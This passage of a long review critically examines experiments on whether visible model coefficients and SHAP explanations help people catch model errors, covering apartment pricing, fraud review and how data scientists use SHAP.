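Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing a model's coefficients helps people catch its large mistakes on individual cases. In four preregistered experiments, they asked 3,800 lay people to price New York apartments, most with the help of a linear model. In three of the experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected a large mistake less than people who did not, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

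### The same predictions in four presentations

The apartment experiments avoid a weakness of the studies by Kaur and colleagues, in which the two tools explained different models. Participants saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, adding bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model's coefficients were either shown or hidden. All participants could see all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two.

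The researchers designed the two models to make similar predictions. They fitted the two-feature model to apartments sold on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015 and rounded its coefficients. For the eight-feature model, they kept those two coefficients and the constant fixed and fitted only the other six coefficients. Each model explains 82% of the variation in prices. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, and the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction.

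The researchers let the two models' predictions differ for only one apartment. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two-feature model predicted $1.2 million while the eight-feature model predicted $1.1 million. For every other apartment, any difference between the groups has to come from how the researchers presented the model.

### Why $1.5 million is too high

The formula of the two-feature model, with the price per square foot that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give in their preprint, is

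price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The most important test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model predicts a price of $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The eight-feature model predicts $1,475,960, so both groups saw a rounded prediction of $1.5 million.

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no sale price. But the published predictions and errors for other apartments allow a comparison.

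| Apartment | Two-feature model's price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 750 sq ft | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 788 sq ft | $878,000 | $1,170,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | none |
| 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms, 1,140 sq ft | $1,580,000 | $1,750,000 |

The three real one-bedroom apartments of about this size sold for $649,000 to $1.17 million. The model prices the invented apartment almost like a two-bedroom with over 400 more square feet. It would price the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000.

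A bathroom probably has such a large coefficient because apartments with more bathrooms usually also have more bedrooms and better fittings. The two-feature model has no column for either, so its bathroom coefficient includes their value. That works for ordinary apartments, but because the model is linear, it adds the same $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment as in a large family home. Its prediction for the one-bedroom apartment is clearly too high, though nobody can say by exactly how much.

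### Easier to simulate, but not followed more closely

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 250 saw each of the four presentations, and 252 had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, gave their own price and then learned the sale price. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the sale price. The two odd apartments always came last, because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

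The first three columns of figures below are averages for the ten ordinary apartments. The last is the average final estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms.

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error against the sale price | Three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, coefficients shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
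| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |

People who saw the two coefficients were much better at guessing the model's predictions, as the researchers had expected, but people who saw eight did worse than those who saw none. Multiplying eight numbers by their coefficients and adding the results is hard without a calculator, and several of the coefficients may have confused people. For example, the coefficient for total rooms was negative because other coefficients already accounted for most of the value of extra rooms.

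The researchers had also predicted that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one on ordinary apartments. They found no significant difference in how far people strayed from the predictions ($155,000 against $151,000). Across both model sizes, people who saw coefficients strayed slightly further (p = 0.016). People would have done better to stay closer, because by the published errors the models were wrong by about $180,000 on average on these ten apartments, while people using them were wrong by more than $230,000. People without a model did worst, with an average error of $331,000.

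Participants given the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those given the hidden eight-feature model, but they followed the predictions no more closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment.

### Closer to the wrong price

For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw coefficients gave prices closer to the model's prediction of $1.5 million than people who did not (p = 0.003). The group with two visible coefficients understood the model best but lowered the price by only about $20,000 on average.

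For the milder case, the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in their deviation from the model's prediction, but people who saw coefficients were further from the true price of $649,000 (p < 0.001). Both results are possible because deviation ignores direction. If the model predicts $1.2 million, estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million both deviate by $200,000, but the first is wrong by $351,000 and the second by $751,000. People with no model were the most accurate on this apartment. The model had helped with ordinary apartments, but here it pulled people towards a bad price whether or not they could see its coefficients.

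New York prices are unusually high, and people from elsewhere might have deferred to the model because they didn't know what apartments there cost. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided all prices by ten, to bring them close to the American median. The main results were the same. The average estimates for the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now priced at about $150,000, were $146,000 and $136,000 with visible coefficients and $132,000 and $122,000 with hidden ones. On the two-bathroom apartment, the difference in deviation was again not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and people who saw coefficients again made larger errors against the true price.

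These effects are reliable but not large. Seeing the coefficients reduced the deviation on the three-bathroom apartment by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, as calculated from the published test statistics. Many people still marked the apartment down after seeing the coefficients, and many who had not seen them did not mark it down.

### Estimates made before seeing the model

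A person can end up close to a model's prediction because they moved towards it or because they already had a similar price in mind. The third experiment measured weight of advice to tell these apart.

This required first estimates that the model had not influenced. In a pilot, people worked through one apartment at a time, pricing it, seeing the model's prediction and then revising their price. After a few rounds, those who could see the two coefficients gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. They had apparently learned how much the model added to the price for each bathroom and square foot. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before they mentioned a model. They recruited 1,000 people and excluded one for technical problems.

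The average weight of advice on ordinary apartments was 0.64 for both models with visible coefficients, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The registered comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, was not significant, and the paper concludes that people followed the former no more closely. But a table in its appendix compares both visible models with both hidden ones, and shows that people gave somewhat more weight to the visible models (p = 0.001). A fifth group saw the hidden eight-feature model's predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

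On the odd apartments, visible coefficients were no longer a disadvantage. People who saw the coefficients deviated from the $1.5 million about as much as people who did not (p = 0.85).

The most obvious explanation is that people look at an apartment more carefully when they price it themselves first, so they remember its three bathrooms when they see the model's price. But the experiment differed from the first two in other ways, any of which could also have removed the difference. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction. They practised on three apartments instead of ten, and without the model, so they had never seen how accurate it was. They could also see their own first estimate when they gave their final one.

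The contrast with the first experiment is also weaker than it looks, because the third experiment's results are compatible with an effect of up to about 0.15 standard deviations in the original direction, not far below the 0.2 in the first. The contrast with the second experiment is better supported. The researchers sensibly suggest asking people for their own estimate before they see a model, but no experiment randomly assigned people to give an estimate first or not.

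### A warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see or not see the coefficients and, separately, to receive or not receive a warning. The warning, shown above the odd apartments, said that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked people to take this into account.

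This time, participants priced the apartments without guessing the model's prediction. They priced the three-bathroom apartment again and a second invented one, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. An ordinary apartment appeared between the two. The formula's price for the 350-square-foot apartment is $1,140,000, including $1,050,000 for its three bathrooms.

| Average estimate | 726 sq ft, model says $1.5 million | 350 sq ft, model says $1.1 million |
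|---|---|---|
| Coefficients shown, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Coefficients hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients shown, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Coefficients hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without a warning, people who saw the coefficients were again closer to the model's wrong price, by about $110,000 for each apartment (p < 0.001 for both). With the warning, people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't gave the same average price for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, their averages differed by $50,000, which was not significant (p = 0.10).

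The researchers conclude that the warning removes the disadvantage of visible coefficients. The evidence for this is good for the larger apartment, where the warning lowered estimates by $160,000 among people who saw the coefficients and by $50,000 among the rest. For the smaller apartment, the reductions were $140,000 and $80,000, and judging from the published averages and tests, that $60,000 difference could easily be chance. The warning's general benefit is well supported, because it lowered estimates for both apartments, whether or not people saw the coefficients.

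### Overload, anchoring and a third possibility

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the results mainly to information overload. Coefficients add numbers to the screen, and people reading them may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The researchers use the term for crowding that draws attention away from part of a display, not for the mental load that Kaur and colleagues measured among GAM and SHAP users.

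They also consider anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants stated a final price while the screen still showed their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the two coefficients might have worked out $1.5 million and then had that figure in view. Those who saw no coefficients tended to guess lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would adjust for the strange layout. Their lower guesses could have pulled their final prices down towards a more sensible figure.

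The fourth experiment tested this account by removing the guess. If anchoring on the guess had caused most of the difference, the difference should have shrunk substantially, but for the two-feature model and the 726-square-foot apartment it only fell from $120,000 in the first experiment to $110,000 in the fourth. Prices for the ordinary apartments in the first experiment are also evidence against this account. People with the visible two-feature model made the guesses closest to the model's predictions, so anchoring should have kept their final prices closest to those predictions as well, but two of the other three groups stayed closer. Anchoring on the guess is at most a small part of the explanation. Anchoring on the model's prediction may well explain why people with a model priced the odd apartments higher than people without one, but it cannot explain why the groups with a model differed,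 because they all saw that prediction.

Overload is consistent with the effect of the warning and with how poorly the group that saw eight coefficients did on ordinary apartments. That group was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, deviated furthest from them and made the largest errors, although its errors exceeded the others' by only about 1% of the average price. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data.

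On the odd apartment, though, people who saw eight coefficients corrected the model's price more than people who saw two, giving an average of $1.38 million compared with $1.48 million. If overload were the cause, people who saw eight should have been the most likely to overlook the three bathrooms, because their screen was the fullest. The two-coefficient screen also showed only three numbers, including the constant, which is not much to take in.

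Another explanation is that people noticed the bathrooms and accepted the model's reason for the price. Few lay people know what a third bathroom is worth in Manhattan. The visible formula adds $350,000 for it, and the pilot for the third experiment suggests that people learned and used such figures. A participant who thought $1.5 million was a lot for one bedroom could use the formula to attribute the price to the bathrooms. P9, the data scientist in the notebook study, reasoned similarly when the age plot made it seem true that 38-year-olds earn more.

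The results with the warning don't show which of these explanations is right, because the warning both pointed out the unusual layout and asked people to take it into account. Pointing it out would help people who had overlooked it, while people who had already noticed it could infer from the request that the formula might not be enough. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by using a warning that only highlighted the number of bathrooms, asking people at the end what they had noticed, or recording where they looked. They acknowledge that they measured none of this, and overload remains a plausible conjecture.

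### What a few odd apartments can show

The main result comes from apartments that all have too many bathrooms for one bedroom. The model overestimated the price of every odd apartment, so the warning might simply encourage people to lower their estimates for anything strange. In practice, software that flags unusual cases would also flag some that the model gets right, and the experiments do not show whether people would then make those predictions worse.

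Two of the three odd apartments were made up and had no true price, so for those two the researchers could measure only how far participants' estimates were from the model's. Even a large gap is weak evidence that a participant noticed a mistake, because estimates also differed from the model's by about $150,000 on ordinary apartments.

The participants were lay people who received a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. An estate agent would probably immediately question an apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and someone with money at stake might check more carefully. The experiments also tested only linear regression and one kind of decision. A GAM's curves might clutter the screen more than coefficients do, or they might make an odd value easier to see.

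Despite these results, reading a model before anyone uses it can still reveal faults. The researchers read the formula, saw that it would put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box. They knew the model and were looking for a fault, whereas the participants, who saw the same $350,000 bathroom coefficient, were trying to estimate a price.

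### Later studies with other models and tasks

Several later studies relate to parts of these findings, but none repeats the test with unusual apartments. The original data and code are public, so the results would be easy to reanalyse.

People also do not seem to follow a readable model much more closely when it is a GAM. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 280 people predicted hourly bike rentals. Some saw a GAM's curves, while others were told only that a model existed and what its average error was. Before starting, 180 of them chose whether to use the model. Seeing the curves increased the share who chose it slightly, but not significantly, while being allowed to adjust its predictions increased that share substantially. Of these 180 people, 97 saw the curves and 83 did not, so the study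 could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors.

In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. Those who were given an explanation of the model made the smallest adjustments and had the smallest errors, but those who were given no explanation rated their own understanding highest. Small adjustments help when a model is usually right, but they would do harm in a case like the three-bathroom apartment, where the model makes a large mistake.

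Readable models seem to be easier to predict only when their formulas are very short. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, asked people to predict the outputs of four types of model, two readable and two not, for house prices and the performance of Portuguese students. People did no better with the readable models. This comparison is less controlled than the one with apartments, because participants predicted a classification instead of a dollar amount and the models differed in more than their presentation. Still, the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because eight visible coefficients did not help people predict the apartment model either. Bell and colleagues also found that people who looked at a decision tree diagram often assumed the top feature was the most important, even when it was not.

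*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* gives a different explanation for why people fail to correct a model. Participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's in roughly the same proportion whether or not they had this extra information. This habit raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

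The same habit could produce many of the apartment results even if nobody noticed a mistake. Suppose a person thinks the three-bathroom apartment is worth $900,000 and always gives the model a weight of 0.6. Their final estimate is $900,000 + 0.6 × $600,000 = $1.26 million, about the average for the group that corrected the model most in the first experiment. If people gave slightly more weight to models with visible coefficients, as they did in the third experiment, their estimates would move closer to the model's predictions, both good and bad.

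That study also found that transparency about inputs helps. People's errors fell by 25% when they learned which features the algorithm used, even though the algorithm itself remained a black box. A list of inputs shows people what information the model lacks, and it takes much less reading than a formula. Teaching people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced errors by 34%.

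The most direct counterexample is *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* by Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), who gave 42 people a deliberately poor model of bike rentals. The model was an explainable boosting machine trained on too little data, and some of its curves were implausible, such as one that predicted more rentals in high winds. Participants saw all the curves and knew the model was imperfect. They practised with feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

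On new cases, participants' average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. When asked which ranges of a feature the model was least reliable in, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. So people who know that a readable model has faults, and who have practised on its mistakes, can improve on its predictions. Kruschel and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They compared a chatbot with written guidance and found no difference in performance, but every participant had the curves, so the gain may have come from the curves, from the warning and practice, or from what participants already knew, such as that few people rent bikes in strong wind.

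## Fraud analysts working with and without SHAP explanations

Fraud analysts check models for a living, whereas the lay people who priced apartments had little reason to check one carefully. An online shop's model scores every payment, and analysts decide what to do with the doubtful ones, often in about a minute. Staff of Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, have co-written papers on three experiments that test whether SHAP helps with this decision. In the newest and largest, from April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of SHAP against no explanation. No version made people more accurate, but several made them more confident.

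### How one review works

The researchers recruited 37 people, who reviewed 3,735 cases in total. Only five were professional fraud analysts. About half of the participants rated their knowledge of machine learning as high, and two thirds had used Shapley-based explanations before, so the results mostly apply to technically trained people. One of the five datasets held card payments from a working fraud system. The others were public tables on pregnancy risks, consumer credit, income and home-equity loans. The researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model on each dataset.

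At the start of a review, the screen shows the model's risk score, between 0 and 1, and where it falls among all the scores in the dataset. A bar chart shows the four features with the largest SHAP values, and short sentences describe them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The reviewer can also look up the case's raw values and see how common each one is. The reviewer then chooses "risk" or "no risk", rates their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marks the explanation as clear or confusing. Reviewers cannot go back to earlier cases.

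Participants saw different versions of SHAP in random order, without knowing which version they were seeing, and got no explanation for some cases. All versions used the same layout, so only the content of the bars and sentences differed.

### Eight ways to hide a feature

The eight versions differ in how they fill a column when its feature counts as unknown. The table applies them to the loan example, with the same new applicant, who earns $28,000, and the same four earlier applicants.

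| Version | What replaces the applicant's income when it is hidden | SHAP value of income |
|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | $0 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | $55,000, the average of the four earlier applicants | +8 |
| Uniform | Any amount from $25,000 to $80,000, all equally likely | +8.7 |
| Marginal | An earlier applicant's income, along with that person's values in the other hidden columns | +8 |
| Joint-marginal | An earlier applicant's income, with the other hidden columns drawn separately | +8 |
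| Conditional | The income of earlier applicants who resemble this one in the known columns | Depends on how the software measures resemblance |
| Counterfactual | $30,000, if the bank accepts scores below 25 and this is the smallest change that gets the applicant accepted | +8 |
| Filtered conditional | The income of earlier applicants with scores in a chosen range, such as below 20 | +12 |

The marginal version is the method used in the loan example. The joint-marginal version gives the same result here because the model is additive, but the two can differ when a model has interactions. With the zero baseline, income seems not to matter because an income of $0 gets the same 12 points as an income of $28,000.

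Calculating exact SHAP values would have been too slow, so the researchers trained neural networks to estimate them for each version. They checked the estimates against a slower sampling method. The two methods agreed on the most important feature in 80% of cases for the marginal version, 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. Participants who saw the conditional or counterfactual version often got a different explanation from the one its definition prescribes.

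### More confidence without more accuracy

The next table shows the estimated effects, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Effects on accuracy, confidence and clarity are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. The effect on time is a multiple of the median review time. All effects are relative to no explanation, except those on clarity, which are relative to the average of all the versions.

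| Version | Accuracy | Time | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
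| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

All eight intervals for accuracy include 1, the value for no effect, but they are wide. If people are right 80% of the time without an explanation, their estimated accuracy with the marginal version is 75%, with an interval from 68% to 81%. A large loss is therefore possible, but only a very small gain. With the joint-marginal version, the estimate is 83%, with an interval from 76% to 87%, so a useful gain remains possible. No version clearly saved time.

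The effect on confidence is less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. All eight estimates are above 1, but only four of their intervals exclude 1. If people without an explanation feel strongly confident in 30% of their decisions, the conditional version raises this to about 40%. The marginal version raises it to 32%, an increase that could be due to chance. The conditional and counterfactual versions had the largest effects on confidence, although their estimated SHAP values were the least faithful to their own definitions.

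Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. Their results are a reason to worry about it, but they do not report how often participants agreed with the model, so they have not shown that explanations led anyone to follow a wrong score. Studies that measure acceptance have a similar limitation. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians accepted a system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values only, but this result does not show whether the advice they accepted was right.

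Participants found the joint-marginal version the clearest, but its small lead over the marginal version could be due to chance. They rated the zero baseline, uniform and filtered conditional versions as more confusing than average.

### Why computed quality scores did not help

Developers often choose between explanation methods by computing quality scores, which requires no human readers. In a deletion test, they remove features in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the model becomes uncertain. In an insertion test, they put the features back in the same order. Another score, sparsity, measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features:

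(|φ₁| + … + |φₚ|) / √(φ₁² + … + φₚ²)

SHAP values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give a ratio of 8/8 = 1, while four values of 4 give 16/8 = 2. A lower ratio means a more concentrated explanation, which many researchers expect to be easier to read.

The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, and the filtered conditional version did best on the insertion test and on sparsity, but participants found both confusing. For individual cases, none of the computed scores predicted higher ratings of clarity or confidence, and more concentrated explanations were associated with lower confidence.

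One likely reason is that these scores measure how well an explanation matches the model, whereas a reviewer wants to know whether the case is risky. If a model wrongly flags a payment because of its delivery address, an explanation that names the address will do well on a deletion test but may give the reviewer no way to tell that the flag is wrong. The scores also do not account for what a reader assumes. In the filtered conditional version, each bar compares the case with a selected group, so a reader who thinks the comparison is with an ordinary average will misread the chart. Participants also could not see many of the differences the scores measure, because the screen showed only four features.

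The researchers tested whether the scores predicted clarity and confidence, but not whether they predicted better decisions. No version clearly changed accuracy, so there was little difference in usefulness for the scores to predict.

### When the model is wrong

People made most of their mistakes on cases the model also got wrong. Each one-unit increase in model error, on the scale used in the analysis, multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 0.19, which would lower someone's accuracy from 80% to 43%. Some of this is probably because the same cases are hard for both people and the model.

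Oliveira e Silva and colleagues included the model's error only as a control. They do not report the effect of explanations separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, so an unchanged average could hide two opposite effects. Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of cases. If explanations raise people's accuracy from 90% to 92% where the model is right and lower it from 40% to 32% where it is wrong, overall accuracy stays at 80% even though people have become worse at catching errors. The researchers have published the review data, so others could test this.

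Two experiments that did separate the cases suggest that the concern is realistic. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) used a tabular task and a text task. Feature-based explanations did not improve decisions and led people to rely too much on wrong predictions, while showing similar examples reduced this reliance.

In the other study, a 2026 experiment titled *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, with or without feature explanations, and counted how often they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. But greater perceived transparency was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and more willingness to hold it responsible, both of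 which were associated with more mistakes. They found no comparable effects when the AI was right.

### Two fraud experiments that seem to disagree

In the earlier Feedzai experiments, the same three professional analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. They saw only payments with mid-range risk scores, because the retailer's system handled most of the others automatically. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and then explanations from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 payments per condition and two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features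 and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Lost revenue, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
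| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, SHAP seemed to recover most of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score. Based on the published figures, adding SHAP to the score raised accuracy by 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 18. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues state that it was not. In the 2022 study, SHAP slowed analysts down, and the change in accuracy was close to zero, give or take 5 points. A small gain in accuracy would fit both results.

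The 2021 gain also depends on an unusually poor result with the score alone, when the analysts declined 25% of the fraudulent payments and 20% of the legitimate ones, barely better than chance. With only 200 payments, some of this may be random variation.

Accuracy in these studies has to be judged against the fraud rate. In 2021, Jesus and colleagues made half of the payments fraudulent, compared with 15% in the retailer's real review queue, which may have misled analysts who expected less fraud. In 2022, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate. An analyst who approved every payment would have scored 50% in the first study and 85% in the second, and 85% is higher than the accuracy of any condition in the table.

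Amarasinghe and colleagues measured accuracy and also lost revenue, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that a missed fraud costs the shop three times the payment's value and that a blocked legitimate payment costs 0.8 times its value on average. For a $100 payment, those losses are $300 and $80. Analysts were most accurate with LIME explanations but also lost the most revenue with them. None of the real explanations produced a statistically significant difference in lost revenue compared with the score alone.

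Analysts in 2022 took longer to decide with SHAP partly because they had an explanation to read and partly because they passed more payments to a senior colleague. The researchers added ten minutes for each payment passed on. Without those added minutes, analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with SHAP and 49 with random features, so real and random explanations took about equally long to read.

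The analysts' confidence followed a pattern similar to that in the 2026 study. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Only the LIME figure was significantly different from the score-alone figure. Analysts were less confident with the fake explanations than with the real ones and rated the information much lower, so they could tell that something was wrong, but their results were about the same with both.

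In both experiments, participants saw the details first, the score second and the explanations last, so practice could account for some of the changes. In the 2026 study, reviewers became much faster as they saw more cases. With only three analysts, one person's habits can also affect the results. In interviews after the 2022 experiment, one analyst reported ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another reported checking each one carefully.

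### Where explanations have helped

A test with students also found no gain. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) gave 102 undergraduates cases from the census data that a model had classified as high earners. The students judged whether the model was right about each case, first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 61%, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. But the students may have been reluctant to change their first answers, which would make SHAP look less useful than it is.

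A second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of 57 people a case only once, with or without SHAP. It was too small to show whether SHAP affected accuracy (odds ratio 1.13, interval 0.49 to 2.61). But SHAP changed which features people considered. In one case, 1 of 17 explanations written without SHAP mentioned the student's plans for higher education, compared with 8 of 27 written with it.

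Some experiments did find a benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP than without either. Since nobody saw the model's prediction alone, the benefit may have come entirely from the prediction. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compared the same kind of help with and without heat maps on images, and found that the heat maps improved factory inspectors' performance by 7.7 percentage points and radiologists' by 4.7.

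*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason for such differences. It reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations helped people detect deceptive texts, where the explanations supplied information people lacked, but hardly helped them judge a text's sentiment, where the explanations supplied no such information. A heat map can direct an inspector to a small defect, but a fraud analyst already has the payment details and the score, and SHAP mostly highlights those same details. The analysts in 2022 suggested using the explanations to gather the decisive details in one window so they would not have to scroll.

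Study quality may matter too. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Its comparison of AI with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants and found a small average gain from explanations. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains.

### Judging a case and judging a model

Five of the seven researchers behind the 2026 study work at Feedzai. There is little sign that commercial interest shaped the result, since a finding that explanations do not improve decisions does little to promote a company in this business. But outsiders cannot inspect the card payment data, and overlapping groups of researchers ran all three fraud experiments using Feedzai's systems.

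A more basic limit is that reviewing a payment is a different job from auditing a model, and none of the three experiments planted a defect in a model or asked analysts whether the model was fit for use. Someone reviewing cases from the census table with the ages filled in as 38, for example, would see a large positive bar for age in the explanation for a 38-year-old, which might look reasonable. They would notice the defect only by comparing people of different ages, and the 2026 screen did not let reviewers return to earlier cases.

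*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) came closer to an audit. In it, 796 online workers were asked to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Each worker compared ten pairs of bar charts, and a control group saw random bars.

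| Explanation | Correct choices, 19 numeric features | Correct choices, 8 extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The screen also showed each model's error on the listing. Someone who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right 50% of the time with the first set of features and 60% with the second. The control group's scores were almost exactly the same. SHAP therefore added about 3 points in one version and 9 in the other. Dinu and colleagues call the benefit of such explanations marginal. Even in the better version, workers with SHAP chose the model from the wrong city about 30% of the time.

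## How novice and expert data scientists use SHAP

Checking a whole model before release is usually a data scientist's job. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were more cautious about deploying a model trained on defective data. In a study published in June 2026, Naqvi and colleagues, including Kaur, examined experience more closely by watching 12 experts and 11 novices explore a model with SHAP.

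### Sorting novices from experts

The researchers first recruited participants through LinkedIn and machine-learning forums on Reddit, and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In the interviews, most of these people knew much less than expected from their scores, and they were using generative AI during the study. The researchers dropped them and recruited again through university newsletters, industry groups and personal contacts. They got 290 responses, of which 108 qualified, and 23 people completed the study.

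Chatbots could also have answered the questions in any recent study where researchers recruited data scientists online and never spoke to them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues also recruited through social media for their 2024 experiment, but their questionnaire refers to 2022 as the present, so chatbots probably answered few of its questions.

The test had 31 multiple-choice questions. The researchers classed participants who scored 33% to 66% as novices and those who scored 67% or more as experts. They then interviewed participants about their work and, in what the paper calls rare cases, changed the label. But the published list of participants shows that seven of the eleven novices scored in the expert range, one of them at 94%, and that one expert scored only 45%. The researchers therefore changed the label for about a third of the participants.

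Experts averaged 81% on the test and 23 months of job experience, compared with 70% and 14 months for novices. However, all the participants were between 21 and 30, and three of the experts had been working for six months or less. The study compares people near the start of their careers with people slightly further along, so it can't show how someone with ten years of practice would use SHAP.

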